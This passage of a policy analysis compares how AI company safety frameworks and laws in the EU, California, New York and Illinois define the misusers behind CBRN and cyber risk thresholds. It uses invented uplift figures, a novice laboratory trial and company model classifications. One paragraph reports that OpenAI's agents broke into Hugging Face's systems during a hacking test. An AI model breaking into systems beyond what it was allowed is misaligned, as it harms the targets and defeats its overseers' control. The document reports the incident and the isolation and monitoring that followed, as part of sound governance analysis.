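METR has also drafted a framework for a hypothetical company, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is based mainly on the Code, and the November version also draws on SB 53. METR warns that the text may not fully comply with either and doesn't consider it state of the art, which is the standard the Code sets for frameworks. The example is therefore best read as an attempt at a bare minimum.

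The draft repeats the Code's cyber and CBRN entries, including the phrase about malicious actors, and adds "non-experts" to its definition of the CBRN tier. A model reaches that tier if it provides "expert-level, interactive guidance" that significantly increases non-experts' chances of developing, acquiring or deploying a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this definition and that developers can choose another.

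The wording pairs expert-level help with a recipient who isn't an expert. METR had already used it in its August version, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so METR wasn't interpreting the enacted statute. The wording does suggest that people who write these documents find it natural for the helper to be the expert. The death toll matches the statute less closely. METR kept its figure of 100 in November, so a weapon that could kill 60 people would fall below the tier but could still meet California's definition.

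Unlike OpenAI, METR also explains the link between its tier and the legal phrase. Successful attacks normally require specialised knowledge, practical skills and substantial resources, and METR reasons that a model at this tier could transfer expertise to people who lack training. METR therefore treats lack of expertise as the barrier in "barriers to entry". A critic could object that some malicious actors have the expertise but lack something else.

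The test for the tier depends more on developers' judgements than its definition does. METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well on biological benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless there is better evidence that it hasn't. The developers of those models had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached the threshold they had set. A company that followed METR's rule would therefore be relying on those developers' judgements, including their assumptions about who might misuse a model.

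METR's cyber tiers measure what a model can do without a human attacker. A model reaches the first tier if it could carry out damaging attacks by itself at no greater cost than human experts. To test this, METR uses challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, and the model has to solve them half the time. The November version adds a second tier at 40 hours. These tiers refer to experts only to measure difficulty, and METR suggests that developers might want to add tiers for models that help human attackers. Without such tiers, a model that coached beginners through attacks might never reach a threshold, although the Code's phrase about barriers plainly covers that kind of help.

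In November METR added a warning that a company might need several tiers for one risk, and gave "uplifting novices and uplifting experts" as an example. For experts, the draft has only a bracketed suggestion of a tier for models that could raise them to the level of a leading state weapons programme. According to METR, a company whose model has already reached the tier for non-experts needs a second tier, because the Code requires at least one beyond what the company's models can do.

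### The Future of Life Institute's comparison with the Code

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with the Code, clause by clause. It found no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. It assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI using voluntary frameworks from April to September 2025, so its findings don't cover the later compliance documents.

The institute found that OpenAI had a structured process for identifying known risks, while Google DeepMind attributed its choice of risks to "early research" without describing a formal method. Meta worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes to the events that could cause them. xAI didn't specify a formal process. Meta also held workshops with experts to find new risk scenarios, but Anthropic's policy specified no measures for finding new kinds of risk before a model's release.

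The findings on risk modelling are more relevant to the choice of actor, because signatories to the Code are expected to base their risk models on scenarios. Anthropic mapped "actors, attack pathways, and harms", according to the institute, but its policy didn't list the resulting scenarios, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks didn't list theirs. xAI had identified critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon but hadn't combined them into scenarios. Only Meta had included its scenarios in its framework.

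An outsider in 2025 could therefore read most companies' thresholds but not the scenarios behind them, which would normally describe the misuser more fully. The comparison has no separate row for the actor because it is organised by the Code's clauses, and the Code has no separate measure on actors. A companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), compares the same frameworks with the Code's rules on safeguards and security.

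### Reviewing a compliance document

A reviewer can check the connection in four steps, for which OpenAI's cyber tiers are a convenient example.

1. Find the legal phrase and compare it with the original. Small changes count, such as "such as by" in place of "This includes". If the company answers to several laws, check each law's wording separately, because a phrase from one can hide the absence of another.
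2. Find the tier that is supposed to satisfy the phrase. For help to human attackers, this is OpenAI's Tier 2. If the document mentions tiers but contains none, the reviewer should ask for the unpublished version or record that the link is missing.
3. List the actors whom the phrase covers and the tier leaves out. Read literally, Tier 2 omits lone hackers, who might face the highest barriers to entry, and large criminal groups and state agencies, which might achieve the greatest increase in impact.
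4. Look for a justification for each omission. A good one might be that another tier covers the missing actor, or that any model able to help that actor would already have reached the tier for someone else.

The last justification depends on who could use the model's output. Leaving out a state agency does little harm if a model that could help it find software flaws would already have helped a small gang. But if only a skilled team could use the output, the agency would benefit first, and the danger could grow before the model crossed the company's threshold.

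## One evaluation result judged under each text

Two companies can agree on what a model does for each kind of misuser and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. This section uses an invented test result to show how this can happen. It then uses two real cases, a laboratory trial with novices and Anthropic's classification of one of its models, to show how much of such a result anyone can obtain in practice.

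### An invented result for three actors

Suppose the harmful project is to make and release a known biological weapon that could kill 2,000 people in one attack. Everyone who tries it intends to do harm. Without the model, they have the internet and a good library but no generative AI. All the figures are invented.

| Actor | Chance of success without the model | Chance with it | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Attempts | Added successes |
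|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone science graduate | 1% | 3% | 3 times | 2 points | 100 | 2 |
| Small group with a specialist | 20% | 24% | 1.2 times | 4 points | 5 | 0.2 |
| State programme | 90% | 91% | 1.01 times | 1 point | 1 | 0.01 |

The graduate gets the largest relative uplift from the model, which triples their chance of success. The small group gets the largest absolute uplift, at four percentage points compared with the graduate's two. The number of added successes is the absolute uplift multiplied by the number of attempts. Graduates account for the most added successes, by ten to one, because so many of them try.

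That lead depends on the figure of 100 attempts, which nobody can measure in advance. If only five graduates tried, the model would add 0.1 successes among them, half as many as among the groups. With ten graduates, the two increases would be equal. A developer could argue that either actor matters more just by changing its guess about how many graduates would attempt mass murder.

Counting failures reverses the original order. The model cuts the state programme's failure rate by a tenth (from 10% to 9%), the group's by a twentieth and the graduate's by about a fiftieth. A chart of failures avoided would therefore suggest that the state programme is the main worry, which would be an odd conclusion.

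The comparison also weights every successful attack equally. If a group's attack killed more than ten times as many people as a graduate's, the groups would account for most of the added deaths even if 100 graduates tried.

### How each text treats the result

| Text | Graduate | Small group | State programme | Who supplies the missing assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, CBRN entry | Covered if a tripling is "significant" | Arguable | Probably not, on these figures | The signatory, with the AI Office reviewing |
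| SB 53 | Covered if the help is "expert-level" | Same condition, and a weaker case | Probably not | The developer |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1, if the model "significantly" helps | Neither | Neither | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | High, if a 3% chance counts as enabling | Neither | Neither | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Covered if the harm is "severe" | Same condition, if "medium resourced" | Not if it is a large programme | Google DeepMind |

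A signatory to the Code must assess this risk whatever the test shows, because CBRN is on every signatory's list. The result affects the risk tier, and so whether the company may treat the risk as acceptable. That judgement depends on the words "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". Tripling a graduate's chance of success looks significant, although 97 in 100 graduates would still fail. The group gains more percentage points, but it faced lower barriers to begin with, and the state programme faced hardly any.

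The Code's other phrase, about increased impact, needs a different test, because the figures here measure only the chance of success.

The signatory fills the gap when it writes its scenarios and tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the Code's requirement as "clear and measurable thresholds". Both "doubles the success rate of science graduates" and "one science graduate in ten succeeds" fit that description, but this model crosses the first threshold and is far below the second. The AI Office could reasonably ask a company with the one-in-ten tier why it would accept a model just below it, since nearly ten attacks would succeed if 100 graduates each attempted one.

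Under SB 53, the quality of the help matters most, and the numbers don't measure it. The graduate's case fits the definition well if the help was "expert-level" and went beyond public information, but not if any laboratory technician could have given it.

The words "materially contribute" then separate the three actors. Assuming the model never causes an attack to fail, there is a two-in-three chance that a graduate's successful attack would have failed without it. The chance is one in six for the group and one in 91 for the state programme. The statute sets no minimum contribution, so one in six might be enough, but one in 91 would be hard to call material. The developer makes these judgements when it defines its thresholds. It also has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, because the risk must be "foreseeable and material".

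The graduate fits the description in Anthropic's CB-1 almost exactly, so the judgment depends on whether the model's help counts as "significantly help". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats its strongest models as if they do. It would probably treat a model that tripled graduates' chances the same way.

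The card's summary also describes CB-1 more loosely than the full definition. In the summary, a model qualifies if it could "meaningfully help" someone "synthesize a known weapon", with no mention of deploying the weapon.

The small group falls between Anthropic's tiers because it has a specialist but is making a known weapon. Even if the weapon were novel, a rise from 20% to 24% wouldn't suggest that the model could replace a world-leading specialist.

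OpenAI's voluntary framework has the same gap for the group, and its compliance document covers the group only in the lowest tier. For the graduate, the result depends on whether OpenAI counts a 3% chance of success as enabling and considers the degree relevant to biology. It could also depend on how OpenAI applies its 2021 baseline, because a graduate limited to older tools might start below 1%, which would make the relative uplift larger.

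Among the developers' thresholds, only Google DeepMind's requires an estimate of the number of attempts, because it depends on "additional expected harm". At 2,000 deaths per success, the 100 graduates add 4,000 expected deaths and the five groups add 400. If there were only five graduates, they would add 200. Google DeepMind decides which of these totals is "severe". If the word describes a single attack instead, all of them might qualify. Google DeepMind also decides whether a group with a specialist is "medium resourced". The wording doesn't cover a large state programme, so the 20 expected deaths that the model adds there don't count.

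Developers are unlikely to have figures this precise, because measuring them would take large trials. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 770 graduates in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. It would need about 1,700 groups in each arm to have the same chance of detecting the group's rise from 20% to 24%.

### A randomised trial with novices

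The largest public trial of this kind, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 participants with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They had eight weeks in a laboratory, from June to August 2025, to work alone on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges.

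The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). The model group succeeded about four-fifths as often (risk ratio 0.79), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

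The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures looked better for the models. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

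This is useful evidence for a novice tier. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates and most studied a science, so they closely match the people described in CB-1. They fit OpenAI's definition less well, because only half came from biological fields. The comparison group had no access to language models, not even AI summaries in search results, so it is close to the baselines in SB 53 and Google DeepMind's framework.

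A developer could use the trial to argue that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices can do in a laboratory within eight weeks. To show that those models were below a novice tier, the developer would also have to explain why a doubling of success wouldn't be "significant" or "meaningful". Newer models might do better, and the trial didn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one project. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

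The trial can't show how much the models would help experts, whom the entry rules excluded, or teams, since participants weren't allowed to ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may get more out of a model because they can spot its mistakes and ask better questions. Similarly, Anthropic's testers noticed that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Specialists may also need less help, so neither observation settles who gains more. But a company that found no effect among novices would have no grounds to assume specialists gain nothing.

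### Anthropic's classification of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company writes that it treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The CB-1 classification is a precaution, so it doesn't establish that graduates succeed more often with the model. The company also reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests, so the evidence on Mythos 5.1 is also relevant to Opus 5.5.

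Some of that evidence came from automated tests with no human user. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Hong and colleagues found that models that do well on such benchmarks may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Applying a novice tier because of high scores is therefore a precaution, since the scores are only weak evidence that novices would succeed.

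SB 53 has no category equivalent to CB-1 and doesn't prohibit the release of a model that reaches it. But according to AGORA's copy of the text, a large developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer can include all of this in a system card.

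The classification also has a legal effect because, according to the Mythos 5.1 card, the definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 apply under both the voluntary policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic's document for SB 53 and the Code. California can therefore hold Anthropic to whatever that framework requires for models that help people with "undergraduate STEM degrees", even though Anthropic chose that example. For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic lists protections such as real-time classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the model.

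A finding of "not CB-2" doesn't rule out that Opus 5.5 can give expert-level assistance in California's sense. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4. The description of level 3 begins with "expert-level" and compares the help to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while level 4 is for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave a 4, which supports the finding on CB-2. But two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time.

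"Expert-level" on the scale may not mean the same as it does in SB 53, and the testers generally used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Still, Anthropic's upper tier, CB-2, sets a higher standard of expertise than SB 53 appears to, so a model could meet SB 53's standard without meeting CB-2's.

The teams in an exercise with Mythos 5.1 were closer to the small group in the invented example. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and asked the teams to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.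 No team worked without a model for comparison, so the exercise did not measure uplift.

The Code's wording could cover such a group more easily than CB-2 does. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but also that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the Code's language about significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors. A signatory that reached this conclusion would have to address the risk in its assessment even though the model was below CB-2.

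Under the Code, Anthropic can accept the risk from a model in CB-1, but it has to justify doing so with the safeguards in place. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the remaining catastrophic risk in this category as low but "still not negligible". It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Code also requires a tier beyond the one the model has reached, and CB-2 meets that requirement.

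Outside testing gives the classification less support than a list of evaluators might suggest. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR as testers. But METR (2026) examined whether the model would speed up AI research, and says its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 and pointed out how much that judgement depends on evaluations with human participants.

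## Who can change or overrule a developer's actor definition

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its description of the people who might use its models to develop new biological and chemical weapons. It didn't need a regulator's permission, because neither the EU AI Act nor the three state laws require a company to get approval before changing the actor described in a threshold. Some of these laws require the company to explain the change, and the European Commission can object to the new description.

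### The rewording of CB-2

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reworded CB-2, the company's upper threshold for these weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm and how. The policy's changelog gives only the same reason.

Anthropic discussed the change further in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by an independent service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It also believed its past arguments that models fell below the old threshold would hold for the new one.

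| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "Threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
| Comparison | None | The team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist |
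| The work | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Designing an agent and deploying it, from start to finish |
| Harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The team's budget and the scale of harm in the right-hand column come from footnotes in version 3.4, and Anthropic lists no change to CB-2 between versions 3.3 and 3.4.

Anthropic had changed its definition of this actor before. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 it had replaced state programmes with expert-backed teams in the definition, and in May it described the teams as well-resourced.

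### Whether any model would be classed differently

Anthropic's claim about its past arguments is partly right. A model that can't significantly help a team that has an expert can't replace that expert either, so an argument that rules out significant help also rules out replacement.

The claim fails for any argument that relied on the scale of harm. Suppose Anthropic had placed a model below the old threshold because it could help a team make a pathogen as deadly as COVID-19, but nothing far worse. Under the new wording, that pathogen is deadly enough to meet the threshold's standard for harm.

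Four invented models show how the classification could change. In each case, the weapon is novel.

| What the model can do | Old CB-2 | New CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time an expert-backed team needs to make and release a weapon far worse than COVID-19, without replacing the expert | Reached | Not reached |
| Replace a leading specialist for a team making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 | Not reached | Reached |
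| Help a team steal an agent far worse than COVID-19 from a laboratory and release it | Reached | Probably not, because the team designs nothing |
| Replace a leading specialist for a team making a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Reached |

The new wording covers a narrower kind of help but a broader range of harm, so calling it a "clarification" is generous. Anthropic may always have meant the replacement of rare experts, but readers of its April text couldn't have known that. The company described its edits that month to its automated research threshold more carefully, calling them mostly clarifications in the changelog itself.

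The closest real case is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below CB-2 the month after the change. Anthropic found that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old threshold's "significantly help threat actors". Mythos 5 might have been below both thresholds, but under the old wording Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the help didn't extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new wording allowed it to argue instead that the model didn't replace a leading specialist.

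For a model that reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. It also plans to identify the most concerning threats and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. It recommends that the whole industry protect such models well enough to stop "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" from stealing them or reliably bypassing their safeguards. The rewording changed only which models these measures apply to.

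Anthropic has explained a change of actor much better than this. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. It reasoned that the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of users reaching a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen if people bypassed the safeguards than if someone stole the model. Few employees could steal a model anyway. This explanation gives critics much more to dispute than the phrase "to better track the threat model of concern" does.

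### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI announced a broader revision of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework to bring its newer safeguards together and reflect the abilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite and reported that most of the framework dates to 2023. At the start of December, the second version, published in April 2025, still appeared to be the latest, so the misusers in its tiers hadn't changed.

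The reasons for the revision have little to do with misusers. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's response included stronger isolation for models in training, closer monitoring of their reasoning and actions, and more training against unauthorised behaviour. A framework built around those measures might describe autonomous models in more detail and leave the description of human misusers largely unchanged.

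Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to use the old levels. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed Astra at Critical under the existing definition. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to cover both "malicious actors using the model" and the model's own unauthorised actions, but it didn't describe the malicious actors further. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

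OpenAI distinguishes between users when it decides who gets access. It refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and at first it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. These rules may affect a would-be attacker more than the wording of a threshold does, and OpenAI can change them without rewriting any tier.

A new version of the Preparedness Framework wouldn't automatically change OpenAI's legal commitments, because the company copied that framework's tiers into its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI replaced "novice" with "expert" only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, California could still hold it to "novice" in the compliance document.

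### Approval inside the companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the board can reject a new actor, but the trust can only advise. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

The Responsible Scaling Officer can also change how the definition applies without an amendment, by making "judgment calls on policy interpretation". These could include deciding whether a team with $800,000 is "well-resourced", because the policy gives millions of dollars only as an example.

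About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the board approved the new CB-2 but wouldn't assess whether it describes the right team.

External reviewers could challenge how Anthropic defines actors in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports describe the company's threat models, and reviewers must address the strength of its reasoning and state where they disagree. A reviewer could object, for example, that Anthropic has overlooked experienced chemists who make known weapons. However, the policy requires external review only when the trust asks for it, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model that could automate AI research. Reviewers can publish their objections, but they can't overrule the company.

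OpenAI's equivalent is a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. A committee member could ask which actors the protections must be sufficient against, but the review doesn't depend on an answer.

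OpenAI also announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These subjects don't include OpenAI's choice of actor, although an assessor testing a safeguard has to imagine someone trying to get past it.

### What the outside checks examine

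Most of the legal checks on a developer concern whether it did what it wrote. Fewer concern whether it wrote the right thing.

| Check | Who carries it out | Does it test the choice of actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing and justifying a material change (California and New York) | The developer | No, but it exposes the choice to criticism |
| Penalties for breaking the framework (California) | Attorney General | No, only adherence |
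| Penalties for false statements (California and New York) | Attorney General | Only if the developer misdescribes its choice or the results |
| Rules on how to implement the RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | Possibly, if the department writes such a rule |
| Yearly audits (Illinois, from 2028) | An independent auditor | No, mainly adherence |
| Framework assessment under the Code | The signatory | Yes, but the company assesses itself |
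| Changelog and delivery under the Code | The signatory, with the AI Office as reader | No, but they show the choice to a regulator |
| Enforcement of the AI Act | European Commission | Yes, as part of judging the risk assessment |

New York's and Illinois' laws don't take effect until January 2027, so for now only California and the Commission could bring a case under any of these rules.

### California's duty to justify changes

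SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. The law doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification.

Calling a change a clarification can therefore affect whether a company must justify it publicly. The definition of CB-2 also applies under Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, so Anthropic had to give the public a justification for the May rewording if it was a material change to that framework. Anthropic could argue that no justification was required if the rewording only clarified what the company already meant. The rewording appears to have been material, since it would move some of the invented models above the threshold and others below it, though a single sentence might have been enough to justify it.

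The 30-day deadline also lets a developer release a model under a definition it has not yet published. Suppose a developer replaces "novice" with "specialist" on 1 March. On 5 March it releases a model that helps novices a lot and specialists hardly at all, with only its ordinary safeguards. On 31 March it publishes the new framework and a justification. The developer has met the deadline, but on 5 March anyone reading its website would have thought the novice tier still applied.

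SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, but it doesn't specify which version counts during the 30 days they have to publish a change. The published version should count. Otherwise a company could escape a commitment by changing it privately before releasing a model, and the public would find out only after the release.

A developer that violates the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can seek. For a company just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold for the full set of duties, that maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

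None of this lets an official reject a threshold for describing the wrong person. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but doesn't approve frameworks. The Attorney General could sue a company that published no thresholds, or one that promised to test with novices and didn't, but would have no case under the adherence rule against a company that promised to test only with specialists and did so.

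A critic has a better chance of challenging the developer under the ban on false statements. If a developer justified switching its actor definition to specialists by claiming that no model's classification would change, and its own tests showed otherwise, that could be a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban would not apply if the developer had admitted that some models would drop below the threshold.

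Requiring a company to follow its own framework has the side effect of rewarding vague wording. A company that specifies "biology graduates with no laboratory experience" can break its promise by recruiting the wrong students for a test, whereas almost any volunteer would fit "low to medium resourced actors".

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and of the developers it covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it has no duty to reconsider the phrase "expert-level assistance" in that definition or to propose a description of the person who receives it.

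### New York's rules and Illinois' auditors

New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the amended RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agency overseeing California's law has no broad rulemaking power.

The department could use its power to make developers state what training, equipment and budget they assume the actor has at each threshold. Such a rule would fit well with the act, which already requires frameworks to describe in detail how developers handle their thresholds. Developers would still choose the actor, but their choice would be much easier to see.

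A rule that required every developer to plan for both novices and specialists would be harder to defend. A developer could object that the act requires it to describe its own thresholds, not to adopt ones the department chose. The department could answer that a threshold for catastrophic risk has to cover the people who might cause a catastrophe. The words "as needed" don't settle the dispute, and a company would probably ask a court to decide it.

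Some of the department's other powers could help it learn which actors companies have in mind. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries cover employees and models working inside the company better than they cover outside misusers. Developers must also file a disclosure statement, but this contains names, addresses, owners and contacts and does not affect thresholds.

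From 2028, the department will also publish a yearly report that can include recommended changes to the law. If it found that companies' definitions varied too much to compare, it could ask the legislature to write a definition. Davis Wright Tremaine says the act's penalties, $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, are for failing to report or giving inaccurate information.

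Illinois' yearly audits could catch real failures, such as a study whose participants don't match the company's tier. An auditor should notice if the tier refers to people with a relevant technical background but the study recruited civil engineers to grow bacteria.

The auditor could check much less if the company had written "a user". A developer that considers only novices, and tests only with them, would pass an audit of adherence to its framework no matter how much its model helped specialists. Auditors might still comment on the gap, but a company that pays for the audit has no reason to encourage them to.

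### The Code's changelog and framework assessment

The EU Code goes further than the state laws because signatories must examine whether their frameworks are adequate (Samwald et al., Measures 1.1 to 1.4).

Measure 1.3 requires each update to have a version number, a date and a changelog that describes "how and why" the framework has changed. Unlike SB 53's duty to justify changes, this applies to every update, including one the company considers a clarification. Anthropic has signed the Code, so if it reworded CB-2 in the framework it gives to the AI Office, it had to record the reason in the changelog.

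Measure 1.3 also requires a framework assessment every 12 months, counted from the date a model goes on the market. The company must do one sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its own adherence. The assessment has two parts:

1. Adequacy: are the framework's processes and measures appropriate for the risks from the company's models, both now and over the next 12 months?
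2. Adherence: has the company departed from the framework, and if so, why?

The adequacy part tests the developer's choice of actor. Suppose a trained chemist used a model to make a known nerve agent, and the developer's framework had tiers only for novices with known weapons and experts with novel ones. A serious incident like this is one of the Code's examples of grounds for an early assessment, even if it involves another company's similar model. The developer would have to ask whether its tiers had missed the kind of person who caused the harm.

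The weakness is that the developer itself decides whether its tiers should change. It could treat one chemist as an exception and keep the tiers as they are. But Measure 1.1 requires the framework to justify its tiers, which would give the AI Office some material for challenging that decision.

The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This helps protect against a company moving a threshold just before a model crosses it. If a company predicted in January that it would reach its next tier by June, and in May it rewrote the tier and changed the date to a year later, an official comparing the two versions would see both changes. The company might have a good reason, but it would have to give one in the changelog.

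Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets unredacted access to a company's framework within five business days of the company confirming it. A company must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, so the Office should have the document for about a week before release. The Code sets no similar lead time for updates, so a company could confirm a new actor definition on the day it releases a model, and the Office might not see the wording until a week later.

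The Office receives a company's framework, but receiving it doesn't imply approval, and the Code doesn't make the company wait for a reply. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, where companies can discuss how to apply the Code. If they agreed on which misusers to plan for, a company that left one out would find that harder to justify. But most of the taskforce's members would be the companies whose choices it was discussing.

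### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider, including an explanation of why its framework refers to novices. If the information isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Like the outside evaluators under the Code, they could choose a different actor from the company's.

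If an evaluation raised a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could ask the provider to reduce the risk. It could also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. Fines for breaches, including false answers to a request for information, can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in California or New York.

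These powers come closest to letting an official overrule a developer's choice of actor, though the Commission wouldn't rewrite the tier itself. It would argue that a company that had left out specialists without a good reason hadn't properly assessed the risk from its model, which Article 55 requires. The company could respond that it had followed the Code, which lets signatories define their own tiers. That would help, but the Code states that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

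The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the omission mattered. The company would have trouble defending a novice-only assessment if the Commission's own evaluators found that the model gave specialists dangerous help. If the evaluators found that specialists gained nothing, the company's choice would look sensible, even if it had never explained it.

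## Legal texts that specify the actor, and whether AI law should

An official could more easily challenge a developer's choice of actor if the law described an actor. A few official texts name a kind of person in a word or two. Two others, one on the theft of AI models and one on attacks against nuclear plants, describe attackers in enough detail for a company to design its defences around them.

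### Texts that name a kind of actor

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, voluntary guidance from the G7 countries, gives the vaguest description. It asks developers to consider how AI could lower barriers to making or using CBRN weapons, "including for non-state actors". That phrase covers actors as different as a student working alone, a cult that employs chemists and a large company. It doesn't exclude governments either, because "including" only introduces an example. The code's entry on cyberattacks mentions no actor.

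EU legislators reused this wording in *Recital 110* of the AI Act. The recital follows the G7 entry closely enough to repeat its missing comma, in "design acquisition", but leaves out the non-state actors. It credits "international approaches" for its list of risks and doesn't explain the omission.

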